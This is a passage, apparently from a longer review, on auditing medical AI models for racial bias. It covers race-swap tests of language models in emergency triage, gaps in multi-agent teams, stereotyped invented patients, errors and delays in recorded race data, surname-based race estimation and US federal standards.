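Every model's sensitivity for Black patients was either 0% or 50%, because each found none or one of two tumours. An exact 95% confidence interval for finding none of two tumours runs from 0% to 84%. Testing 12 models adds little information, since all examined the same two patients. In another collection, E-Coast, MedNeXt's sensitivity was higher for Black patients (55%) than for White patients (43%), with about 20 tumours in each group. BenchX therefore provides little evidence about how well these models work for Black patients,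 despite its size.

How the scan was taken had a clearer effect. In a third collection, MedNeXt found 71% of tumours on scans taken when injected dye had reached the veins, but only 14% on scans without dye. If hospitals scan racial groups with different protocols, this effect could look like a racial gap in an audit that compares only race.

Chen and colleagues also added artificial tumours to MedNeXt's training data. In E-Coast, sensitivity rose from 55% to 95% for Black patients and from 43% to 95% for White patients. But the retrained model also raised more false alarms, which lowered its F1 score for Black patients from 71% to 67%, a drop that an audit of sensitivity alone would have missed.

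### Tracing gaps through an agent

Some newer systems combine several models. In MedRAX, a chest X-ray agent, a language model reads a question, then repeatedly chooses a tool and examines the result until it can answer. The tools include a disease classifier, a report writer and a segmentation program that outlines parts of the image. An audit of the final answers could find a gap without showing which step produced it.

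Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, divided the process into stages. They ran MedRAX with five different language models on 2,500 questions from published cases and 2,000 questions about 400 MIMIC-CXR studies. They compared men with women, and patients under 60 with older patients, but did not compare racial groups. The audit examined three possible sources of a gap:

- Tool exposure: when the agent uses a given tool, are its final answers equally accurate for both groups?
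- Tool transition: does the agent follow different sequences of tools? For each pair of tools, the researchers calculated the chance that the second follows the first, then subtracted one group's figure from the other's. If the agent went from classifier to segmentation in 30% of cases for men and 20% for women, the difference would be 10 points.
- Reasoning: do the written answers differ in quality, in how often they use words such as "possibly", or in how often they mention the patient's demographics?

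Overall accuracy typically differed by two to four points between groups. On questions where the agent used the segmentation tool, the gap reached 50 points. The agent's choice of tools also varied, more by sex than by age. For example, when the patient was male or older, it returned more often to the tool that locates findings in an image.

These figures need care because Xu and colleagues report the size of each accuracy gap but not its direction. Random variation always produces a gap above zero when measured this way, and the interval around it cannot include negative values, so the interval of 0.2 to 7.1 points they report for one model is not evidence of a real difference. Gaps for individual tools are even less certain when the agent uses a tool on only a few questions.

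The same method could compare racial groups, but some groups would soon become too small to compare. About 3% of the MIMIC-CXR images with a recorded race come from Asian patients, so a random sample of 400 studies would include only about 12 from Asian patients, and fewer for any one tool. An auditor would have to select patients by race in advance to have enough in each group at every stage.

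## Experiments that change only the stated race

A race-swap test runs a model on copies of one case that differ only in the patient's stated race, then compares the answers. Researchers use it mainly on language models, whose input is often a clinical note that mentions race. An auditor can change the race in a written case by editing one word, but cannot easily change it in an X-ray.

### From résumés to emergency cases

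The method comes from research on hiring. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. They gave some a name more common among White Americans, such as Emily, and others a name more common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. Résumés with White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks. An employer can usually give a plausible reason for rejecting any one applicant, so the discrimination showed only in the comparison. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites the experiment for this point and applies it to medical AI.

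In a medical audit, the auditor changes "47-year-old White male" to "47-year-old Black male" and keeps the rest of the text the same. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor usually runs each version several times. The auditor then counts how often the answers differ between the two versions and in which direction.

A race-swap test compares each patient's case with a copy in which only the stated race is changed. It needs no outcome data, unlike a performance audit, which compares different patients. It also avoids the problem of small groups, because an auditor with 1,000 cases can write a Native Hawaiian version of each one.

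However, the test measures only how a model responds to the stated race. The care-management algorithm described earlier did not use race, so a race-swap test would have found no gap, although the algorithm understated how ill Black patients were. A model can also fail a swap test despite passing a performance audit. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on 18,714 emergency cases and swapped the patient's gender. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, leaned toward one gender when the stated gender changed, yet its calibration against hospital admission differed by only 0.013 between men and women.

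### What tests of single models have found

*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, an early study, had GPT-3.5-turbo write medical reports on 200 patients and varied the patients' stated race. In 16 reports the model restated the patient's information in a biased way, and in 21 its diagnoses differed significantly between groups. It wrote that some Black men had taken a safari trip in South Africa, which was not in their records.

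Mahmud Omar, Shelly Soffer and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different social backgrounds. They collected more than 1.7 million answers, or about six per version from each model.

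The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and no clinical guideline accounted for them.

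That consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but in a study this large, even small differences can be statistically significant. With about 50,000 answers for each background, a difference of one percentage point could be significant. The study also presented each case as a single written description. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, from Mount Sinai, the hospital system behind the study, says the researchers planned next to simulate multistep conversations and to pilot models in hospitals.

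Several later tests concern triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on public emergency records, each rewritten in 12 versions that combined two sexes with six racial categories. No model rated White men the most urgent on average. The table shows how many levels more urgent the average answer was for Black men than for White men. This gap depended heavily on whether the model answered at once or first reasoned through the case in writing.

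| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.38 | −0.03 |

GPT-4o-mini without reasoning produced the widest gap between any two groups, with averages of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for White men. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason before it answers, showed no significant difference by race. Lee and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, but they did not test this. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are better evidence about the effect of reasoning than about current products.

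Results for diagnosis also vary by model. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2025) changed the race in ten emergency cases and checked where five models ranked the experts' top three diagnoses. They found no significant differences between racial versions for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3, two for Gemini 2.5 Pro, four for Llama 3.3 and eight for Grok 3. If they compared every pair of races in every case, they made 60 comparisons per model. About three of those would be significant by chance, and only Grok 3 had clearly more than that.

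### Separating race from any other change of wording

A language model's answer may change when any word changes, even one unrelated to race. *Compared to What?* (2026) examined this problem with Q-Pain, a set of 50 written cases about pain treatment. Only one of its race comparisons in three models was significant against a fixed baseline sentence, a difference between Asian and White patients in the old model GPT-2 Large. That difference was no longer significant (p = .43) when the researchers compared it with paraphrases that altered the text as much as the race swap did.

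The same method found very strong gender bias in a test about occupations, so it can detect an effect, though fifty cases may be too few to reveal a small one. The number of changed answers is weak evidence of bias by itself, because random sensitivity to wording can also change answers. Those random changes should go up about as often as down, so changes mostly in one direction are stronger evidence.

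### A test of teams of agents

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang and colleagues took 120 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of emergency records, and wrote each case in five versions: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and no stated race. Five models that anyone can download then assigned triage levels. For each version, five copies of a model answered separately, and the researchers took the median. They repeated this 12 times per case, which gave 1,440 comparisons between the Black and White versions for each model.

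| Model | Comparisons with a different triage level | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Average gap after the copies conferred, in triage levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025–0.042 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039–0.061 |

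The five models rated the Black version as more urgent in 462 of the 574 comparisons where the ratings differed. If all 112 differences in the other direction were noise, and noise produced another 112 in which the Black version was rated more urgent, the remaining 350, about 5% of all comparisons, would be the effect of the stated race.

The researchers next let the five copies confer. Developers of medical AI increasingly build such teams in the hope that the members will correct one another's mistakes. In each of two rounds, a copy saw the decisions of some of the others and could revise its own. A final call to the model, in the role of senior physician, turned the five decisions into one. The team had four possible arrangements:

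- Every copy saw all the others.
- The copies formed a ring, and each saw its two neighbours.
- The copies formed a chain, and each saw only the one before it.
- One central copy saw the other four, and they saw only the central copy.

Each of the five models ran three times in each of four arrangements, making 60 team runs. The average triage level was more urgent for the Black version than for the White version in 57 runs and equal in three. Hispanic patients were also triaged as more urgent than White patients in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement, and Asian patients were in 18.

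The gap is small. The largest average gap, 0.069 of a triage level, is equivalent to moving seven in 100 Black patients up one level. The mean across all 20 combinations is equivalent to moving between four and five. On the 60 cases the researchers scored against the recorded triage level, the teams were off by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 levels, at least ten times the racial gap.

All 60 runs used the same 120 patients, so their results are not independent. In one arrangement, Llama's teams gave different levels to the two versions in 14 of 360 pairs, always in favour of the Black version. Those 14 pairs could come from as few as five patients. Agreement among models from different developers makes the direction of the difference more convincing, but a larger set of cases would be a better test.

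Wang and colleagues also argue that every model has some arrangement that amplifies its gap, but the evidence for this is thin. The arrangement cannot affect the copies' answers before they confer, yet Mistral's gap at that stage ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements. That spread can only be due to chance, and it is larger than any of the changes between the first answers and the final decisions.

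### Why ordinary checks missed the gap

These teams would have passed an audit of accuracy, because their average error differed by at most 0.044 of a level between the Black and White versions. The models tended to underestimate urgency, so rating some Black patients as more urgent brought those answers closer to the recorded level.

Reviewing decisions one at a time would not have helped either. One case concerned a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a medical procedure and a history of sudden cardiac arrest. All five copies of Qwen3 put the White version at level 3. Three initially put the Black version at level 2, and the other two switched from 3 to 2 after receiving the other copies' answers. A doctor who read either record alone would find a unanimous and defensible decision. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering".

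When the researchers asked two of the models to explain their decisions, the final triage level differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those pairs mentioned race, so reading them would not have alerted anyone to the differences.

A race-swap test on each model alone reveals the racial gap, because the gap was present before the copies conferred, though it can miss other effects. When the researchers swapped sex, Qwen3 showed no gap alone or in the team's final decision, but during the first round of discussion the gap in scan recommendations shifted in ten cases, each time toward men. A shift that disappears before the final decision does not directly harm patients, so the most important test is still to compare the whole system's final output before and after a swap.

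Most of the attempted remedies failed. Neither telling the final call to ignore race nor removing race from its input text changed the gap by more than about 0.02 in any combination. By then the effect was already in the five copies' numbers. Asking every copy to set aside its stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Wang and colleagues recommend giving each copy of a model a different version of the same patient and letting the copies confer. When every copy saw all the others, the gap between the copies given the Black and White versions fell by 67% to 94%. When the copies were arranged in a chain, the gap grew for three of the five models. These figures measure agreement within a team that issues one decision, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier gaps between two versions of a patient.

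Deleting race from the text given to every copy also removes the gap, by definition, and it barely affected accuracy. Deletion is the simpler remedy for triage, where a patient's race should not matter. The mixed team might work better when other details still reveal the patient's race, but the study did not test this.

### Names, ambulances and other indirect cues

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gives models the same pain cases under eight patient identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. It compares cases that state the patient's race and sex with cases where only the patient's name suggests them. The second part of the study covers 24 model configurations, including the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Names are a realistic cue because real records contain them, but they can also suggest class or nationality.

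Other tests vary circumstances that are more common in some racial groups than in others. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase to a case, such as a statement that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance, and compares the triage level with that of the original case.

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such cues on GPT-4o-mini with 220 emergency records. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable wording, such as living close to the hospital or more than an hour away. For three quarters of the cues, the two wordings led to significantly different triage levels. Some cues moved the level in the same direction with either wording, which suggests that the model was reacting more to the cue's topic than to what the wording meant.

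One cue was arrival by ambulance, which the model treated as a sign of greater urgency. In the hospital's records, White patients arrived by ambulance more often than Black patients with the same triage level. The cue could therefore give White patients an advantage even if the model ignored race.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Ambulance arrival may indicate how ill someone really is, and so may other cues on the list, such as a hospital stay in the past two weeks. Zhang also did not calculate how large a racial gap the ambulance cue would produce. Still, a race-swap test cannot measure the combined effect of stated race and means of arrival, because it holds the means of arrival fixed. If the word "Black" raises urgency and arriving by car lowers it, the two effects could partly cancel in real patients.

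### Patients that models invent

A related test leaves the race blank and asks the model to fill it in. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) asked o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to write cases of 18 diseases in US patients. Ten prompts per disease, each run 100 times on both models, produced 36,000 invented patients. The researchers compared the racial mix for each disease with published US figures and with the results of an earlier study of GPT-4.

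| Model | Over-representation of Black patients, median across diseases | Diseases with an error above 20 points for at least one race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 points | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 points | 14 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 points | 16 of 18 |

Depending on the disease, o3-mini under-represented Black patients by as much as 12 points or over-represented them by as much as 75. Both models over-represented Black patients in diseases that medical teaching associates with them, including sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia and high blood pressure.

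These numbers partly reflect how the researchers asked the question. A model that writes one typical patient each time will exaggerate the largest group even if it has learned the true rates. If 60% of patients with a disease were Black, a model that always chose a Black patient would overstate their share by 40 percentage points. This cannot explain the results for high blood pressure, because most Americans who have it are not Black. There the models seem to have chosen the group they associate most strongly with the disease. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning used phrases such as "more prevalent in" when it picked a patient's race, but cited no rates.

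Reasoning thus seems to help a model ignore a stated race, as Lee and colleagues found, but not choose a realistic one. Instructions may not be enough either. Xing and Gouliev told five models to follow real disease distributions and avoid stereotypes, but all five departed significantly from the true racial mix in all ten diseases tested. The errors also depend on where and how developers build a model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Baichuan, a Chinese model, was more likely than its rivals Qwen and Ernie to under-represent China's minority ethnic groups.

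Invented patients matter most directly for medical teaching, where students might learn from cases that nearly all describe one group. Docking and colleagues leave to future research whether a model that generates stereotyped patients also treats real patients differently.

### How nurses triage

Human triage decisions often differ by race in the opposite direction from these results. Observational studies have found that nurses assign Black and Hispanic patients less urgent levels than White patients with the same complaint, according to *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026). *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* found that Black patients with substance use disorders had lower odds of being assigned an urgent level than White patients, after adjustment for other differences.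 The largest differences were among levels 2, 3 and 4.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* covers 74,564 behavioural health visits. Staff assigned a more urgent triage level than necessary in 58.1% of visits by Black children, 58.2% by Hispanic children and 56.3% by White children. They assigned a less urgent level than necessary slightly less often to Black and Hispanic children than to White children.

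Researchers cannot use such records to fully separate a nurse's bias from real differences between patients. The standardized-case study was therefore something close to a race-swap test on nurses. Researchers filmed four emergency cases, each with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and showed each nurse one randomly chosen version of each case. The 191 participating nurses gave too low a level to 18% of White, 22% of Black and 24% of Hispanic actors.

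After adjustment, the odds of under-triage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic as for White actors (95% interval 1.002 to 2.82) and 1.53 times as high for Black actors (0.91 to 2.56). Only the Hispanic result is statistically significant, and it is barely so. The two estimates are too close to show that nurses under-triage Hispanic patients but not Black ones. Only 24% of the invited nurses responded. Each version also had a different actor, so one convincing performance could look like an effect of race.

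If these estimates are right, nurses and language models shift the triage of Black patients in opposite directions by roughly similar amounts. The nurses under-triaged Black actors four percentage points more often than White actors, while the model teams moved a net four or five Black patients in 100 up a triage level. But the two measures differ, and the nurses' figure for Black actors could be due to chance.

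### Bias or compensation

The models' tendency to treat Black patients as more urgent could be a useful correction. Suppose nurses record Black patients' pain as milder than it is, so that among patients with identical records, 14% of Black patients and 10% of White patients need intensive care. Treating the Black patients as more urgent would then reflect a real difference in risk. This is the outcome shift described earlier, where the best predictor uses the patient's group.

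Wang and colleagues reject this defence, arguing that care should depend on what patients need and not on who they are. Over-triage also takes staff and beds from other patients and can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions.

A race-swap test cannot show whether the models are compensating for bias, because both versions of a case describe one patient with one true level of urgency. The accuracy figures do not show this either. The triage levels in MIMIC-IV-ED come from nurses' first assessments, which Lee and colleagues describe as prone to mistakes, and these may contain the same bias that the model is supposed to correct. An auditor would have to compare real Black and White patients with similar records. If the models are compensating, the Black patients should need urgent care more often, by about as much as the models predict.

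The existing results make compensation look unlikely. The models in *Disparity Laundering* also favoured Hispanic and Asian patients over White ones, though the errors in patients' records may differ between groups. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, most of the difference between racial groups disappeared when models reasoned first, which would be odd if the difference reflected sound medical knowledge. A learned reaction to racial words is the more likely explanation. Even if favouring some groups offset the bias of nurses at one hospital, it would overcorrect at a hospital where nurses triage fairly.

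### Whether changing a word changes race

Some scholars doubt that anyone can change a person's race or sex alone. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann made this argument about sex in 2020. They argued that social roles and expectations are part of what makes someone a man or a woman in a given society, not just effects of a separate trait called sex, so it is impossible to change a person's sex and keep everything else the same.

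The same argument applies to race. A patient's neighbourhood, insurance and past treatment by doctors may be part of what being Black means in the United States. A White patient's record with only the stated race changed to "Black" may therefore describe a very unusual person, and a model's answer may reveal little about how the model treats most Black patients. If clinicians mention race less often when a patient is White, the phrase "White male" is also unusual and could itself affect the model's answer, which is a good reason to include a version with no stated race.

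A defender of race-swap tests can accept much of this. The test shows that a model answers differently when one word of the text changes, and that result does not depend on any theory of race. If the word should not affect the decision, as in triage, the difference is a fault in the model. Similarly, an employer who interviews Emily but rejects Lakisha with an identical résumé has done something wrong, even though a first name captures very little of what it means to be Black.

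The reply supports only the narrow finding that the model responds to the word "Black". It does not show that the model favours Black patients, because real patients also differ in how they reach the hospital, what insurance they have and what earlier doctors wrote down. To measure the combined effect of those differences, an auditor needs the records of real patients, including a reliable entry for race.

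## How race gets into the record, and what the law asks or allows

An audit that uses patient records relies on race data entered by a patient, receptionist or nurse, who chose from the options set by whoever configured the hospital's software. If the data cover several hospitals, an analyst has also had to merge their different sets of options. Errors at any of these steps can change the size of the measured performance gap, and sometimes its direction.

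### From the registration desk to the dataset

Even patients who report their own race may find too few options on the form to describe themselves accurately, as Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues point out in *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024).

Most American hospitals keep electronic records with race categories based on a list maintained by HL7, which sets standards for health data. Each health system can adapt the list. Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, cite an analysis of 56 health care institutions that found ten different schemes in use and many categories that did not fit a common scheme.

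Anyone who merges such records needs rules for entries that don't match. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) describe their rules for data from more than 1,000 primary care practices. They converted menu choices and free text to the 1997 federal categories, plus "Multiracial" and "Other". Patients who gave their ethnicity as Hispanic or Latino counted as Hispanic in addition to any race they had reported. The researchers used a keyword search to find answers such as "declined" and "unknown", and treated them as no answer. If a patient had reported race more than once, the researchers kept the first report.

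These rules affect who appears in the results. The study classified only 0.9% of adults as multiracial, while about 10% of Americans reported two or more races in the 2020 census. The researchers expected to undercount this group because their software used simple text rules. They classified another 4% as "Other" and left them out of the main analysis.

Federal agencies generally may not offer "Some Other Race" as an answer, according to OMB, but hospitals often have an "Other" option. This category can include people with little in common, such as patients who found no suitable category and patients whose original answer a computer could not translate. The most striking result in the Stanford audit described earlier concerned Hispanic patients whose race was listed as "Other", so an auditor who discards this category may exclude the patients a model serves worst.

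Venkataramani and colleagues compare two national health surveys from 2022 that also differ in how they record race. One let people choose several races and offered seven Asian subgroups, while the other sorted everyone into mutually exclusive groups such as "Mexican American" and "Non-Hispanic Black". The Dominican woman in the earlier example could be recorded as both Black and Hispanic in the first survey but only as "Other Hispanic" in the second.

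### How often entries disagree or are missing

Even patients who report their own race may give different answers on different forms. In October 2025, Venkataramani and colleagues asked 955 American adults the new federal question, which combines race and ethnicity. All of them had answered the older pair of questions at least three months before. After the researchers converted the new answers to the old categories, 12% of people had a different answer. Clerks could not have caused these differences, because people answered for themselves both times. Some people may have changed their minds between surveys, so the new wording may not account for the whole 12%.

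A hospital's own data seldom show such disagreements, because finding one requires at least two answers from the same patient. Fewer than 1% of the patients studied by Gosciak and colleagues had reported their race more than once.

Missing entries are easier to count. About 900,000 of the 7.8 million patients in the primary care data, or 11%, had no usable race on record. In the analysis of 56 institutions, the problem was worst for Hispanic patients, possibly because some see no suitable answer when a form asks about race separately from ethnicity.

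### How wrong entries change a performance gap

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. A model misses 20% of the patients in group A and 40% of those in group B, so its false negative rate is 20 percentage points higher for group B.

Suppose clerks enter the wrong group for one patient in ten, at random. Recorded group B then contains 90 patients who belong there and 90 who belong in group A. The model missed 36 of the patients who belong in B and 18 of those who belong in A, or 30% of the recorded group. The miss rate for recorded group A barely changes because only 10 of its 820 patients belong in group B. The measured gap is about ten points, half the true gap. Random errors usually shrink gaps in this way, and they distort the figures for small groups most.

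Errors in recorded race can distort an audit more when they are related to illness or access to care. Suppose a model relies on past visits and therefore misses patients who rarely see a doctor. Staff have also had few chances to ask these patients about race, and the software enters "A" when nobody has asked. If 30 of the 40 missed patients in group B are recorded as A, the model seems to work better for group B than it does.

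| Errors in recorded race | False negative rate, recorded group A | False negative rate, recorded group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% |
| One patient in ten, at random | 20% | 30% |
| 30 of the 40 missed patients in group B entered as A | 23% | 14% |

The same process can create a gap where none exists. If the model missed 20% of ill patients in both groups, and half of the missed patients in group B were recorded as group A, the audit would show miss rates of 21% for group A and 11% for group B.

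Leaving the field blank is safer than entering a default, but only if the auditor looks at the blanks. In the last row of the table, an auditor who dropped the 30 patients with blank entries would still find a rate of 14% in group B and would not see that the model had missed all 30. Keeping "unknown" as a separate group would show this.

### Entries that arrive late

A patient's race may be missing from the record when an auditor needs it and appear months later. Gosciak and colleagues could measure such delays because their data, which covered all 50 states, kept a dated copy of every change to a patient's record. They studied 5.3 million adults whose race eventually became available. For each patient, they counted the days between when race could first have appeared and when it did. The count started once the patient's date of birth had appeared and the practice had supplied at least one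 person's race.

Race arrived late for 73% of patients, and for more than half of all patients the delay was at least 60 days. The dates show when the data reached the researchers' supplier, not when the patient answered, so part of the delay may have occurred after the visit. An outside auditor would face the same wait. The published percentages imply these rates by group:

| Group | Share of patients with a delay |
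|---|---|
| White | 75% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 74% |
| Asian | 73% |
| Black | 73% |
| Hispanic | 67% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 67% |

Entries for American Indian and Pacific Islander patients also tended to arrive sooner than those for White, Black and Asian patients.

Patients with delayed entries were older and less healthy, and visited more often. They were over ten percentage points more likely to have had an HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar. An early audit therefore covers an unusually healthy set of patients.

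To measure the effect of missing race data, the researchers calculated health statistics twice for 1.8 million patients from the first three months of 2018. The first calculation used the race data available just after the quarter ended, when 41% of patients had no recorded race. The second used the same health data after the missing race entries had arrived. This table shows how far the first calculation fell short of the second, in percentage points.

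| Share of patients with | American Indian or Alaska Native | Asian or Pacific Islander | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An HbA1c test | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| An electrocardiogram | 1.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| A diagnosis of high blood pressure | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Errors of similar size cancel when an auditor compares two groups. The early figures for HbA1c tests were more than five points too low for both Black and White patients, but the gap between the two groups was off by only 0.1 points. For electrocardiograms, however, the gap between White and American Indian patients was off by 3.8 points.

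Results for smaller areas were less stable. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a gap of more than five percentage points. Across individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points. Many practices probably had few patients in some groups, so a handful of late entries could change a percentage substantially.

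The study looked at diagnoses, tests and procedures, not an AI model's errors. Its results suggest that early audits of models could also go wrong, but don't show by how much. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that a provider could exploit the delays to get a more favourable audit. One precaution is to repeat the audit on the same patients a year or more later. After three years, 99.85% of the study's patients had a recorded race, and the average error had fallen below 0.1 points.

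The cause of the delays is uncertain. White patients had the most delays but were not much more common among patients whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a race, so patients' reluctance to report their race seems to explain little. Delays varied with the brand of record software and were less common at practices that also used software for billing and administration. Better software and intake procedures might therefore prevent some delays.

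### Estimating race from a name and an address

When race is missing, researchers often estimate it. The best-known method in US health research is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines a Census Bureau list of the racial make-up of common surnames with the racial make-up of the patient's neighbourhood, and gives the probability that the patient belongs to each of six groups.

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents. A Black resident of the country is then three times as likely as a White resident to live in that neighbourhood, so someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

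An auditor can then use the probabilities as weights. This patient would count as three quarters of a patient in the Black group and one quarter in the White group. Wastvedt and colleagues recommend this over assigning each patient to the most likely group because weights keep more of the information.

Gosciak and colleagues tested a version of the method that also uses first names. Its AUROC was 0.94 for identifying Hispanic patients, 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and 0.34 for "Other", which is worse than random guessing. Accurate guesses about individuals also don't guarantee an accurate estimate of the gap between groups. The estimates reduced the average error in health statistics for all six outcomes in the study, but significantly reduced the error in gaps for only three.

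Suppose 1,000 ill patients live in two neighbourhoods, 500 in each. Group A makes up 80% of the patients in the first and group B makes up 80% in the second. The auditor knows only these percentages. The model misses 20% of ill patients in group A and 40% in group B, wherever they live.

It therefore misses 120 patients in the first neighbourhood and 180 in the second. The weighted false negative rate is (0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 180) / 500, or 33.6%, for group B and 26.4% for group A. The audit finds a gap of 7.2 percentage points when the true gap is 20. Every probability is correct, but the weights do not capture that the model misses a larger share of group B than of group A within each neighbourhood.

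The weighted estimate would be right if the model's errors depended only on the neighbourhood. Suppose it missed 20% of people in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second, whatever their group. The true rates would be 24% for group A and 36% for group B, and the weighted rates would match them. So imputation works best when names and addresses capture whatever causes the gap, and badly when the cause is something else that differs by race, such as clinicians treating patients of different races from the same street differently.

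Wastvedt and colleagues derived a formula for the error in a group's weighted false negative rate:

error = [F × (1 − W) × ε − W × (1 − F) × ε′] / s

F is the false negative rate for all patients, W is the weighted rate for the group, and s is the group's share of ill patients. The other two terms measure errors in the estimated probabilities of belonging to the group. ε is the average estimated probability among the ill patients the model missed, minus the group's true share of those patients. ε′ is the same difference among the ill patients the model flagged.

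In the first version of the example, group B makes up 67% of missed patients, but missed patients' average probability of being in group B is 56%, so ε is −0.107. Group B makes up 43% of flagged patients, whose average probability of being in group B is 47%, so ε′ is 0.046. With F at 0.3, W at 0.336 and s at 0.5, the error is −6.4 points. Subtracting it from 33.6% gives the true rate of 40%.

An auditor without race data can't calculate ε or ε′, so Wastvedt and colleagues propose trying a range of plausible values for each. If ε is between −0.15 and 0 and ε′ is between 0 and 0.05, the true rate for group B lies between 33.6% and 41.9%. They demonstrate the approach on an algorithm that informs treatment for osteoporosis. These bounds are reliable only if the chosen ranges contain the true values of ε and ε′. A hospital could base the ranges on patients who have reported their race, but the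 study of delays suggests that these patients may be healthier than those who haven't.

### The revised federal standard

The standard that combines race and ethnicity in one question remains in force, but agencies have been slow to adopt it. OMB (2025) confirmed in September that its provisions "continue to be in effect" but postponed two deadlines. In December, Michigan Public (2025) reported that an official, Mark Calabria, had said the extra time would let agencies implement the changes "while we review". OMB (2026) then gave agencies another year, until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans for the change, but did not move the deadline for changing the forms.

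The Census Bureau had planned to use the new question in its 2027 American Community Survey. It has since dropped that plan, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

The directive applies to federal agencies, not directly to hospitals, but Venkataramani and colleagues expect hospitals and states to begin adopting its categories. During the transition, two hospitals may use the same word for different groups. The 1997 standard includes people of Middle Eastern or North African origin in "White", while the 2024 version gives them their own category. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives estimates of 3.1 to 5.2 million for this population, depending on how researchers use ancestry, race and other information.

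When a hospital changes the racial categories on its form, a model's measured performance for a group can therefore change even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model's sensitivity was 80% among White patients under the old form, and a tenth of the ill patients in that group choose a new category. Sensitivity among the remaining White patients would be 78% if the model had flagged all of those who left, and 89% if it had flagged none of them. The hospital cannot tell from the old results alone where in this range the new figure should fall.

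Venkataramani and colleagues found a much wider range in their survey. A researcher who knew the diabetes rate among people who were Hispanic under the old questions, and how many of them were also Hispanic under the new one, could only place the rate for the new Hispanic group between 9% and 39%. The actual rate in the survey was 13.6%. They recommend asking both versions for a time, which would let a hospital compare audits from before and after the change.

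The proposal to remove race from the 2030 census could also affect audits, because BISG uses data on the racial makeup of each neighbourhood. According to Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), the proposal would leave the American Community Survey alone. But that survey covers only a sample of households, so its figures for a single neighbourhood are less precise than a full count.

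### US rules on disclosure and discrimination

Federal rules have required software developers to disclose information about their models and prohibited hospitals from discriminating, but neither obligation requires an audit by race.

The disclosure rule, HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs federal certification of health record software. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included its intended population, the data behind it, its known risks and its performance. Developers also had to identify when race was an input, as ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) explains. Each hospital decided which staff could see the information.

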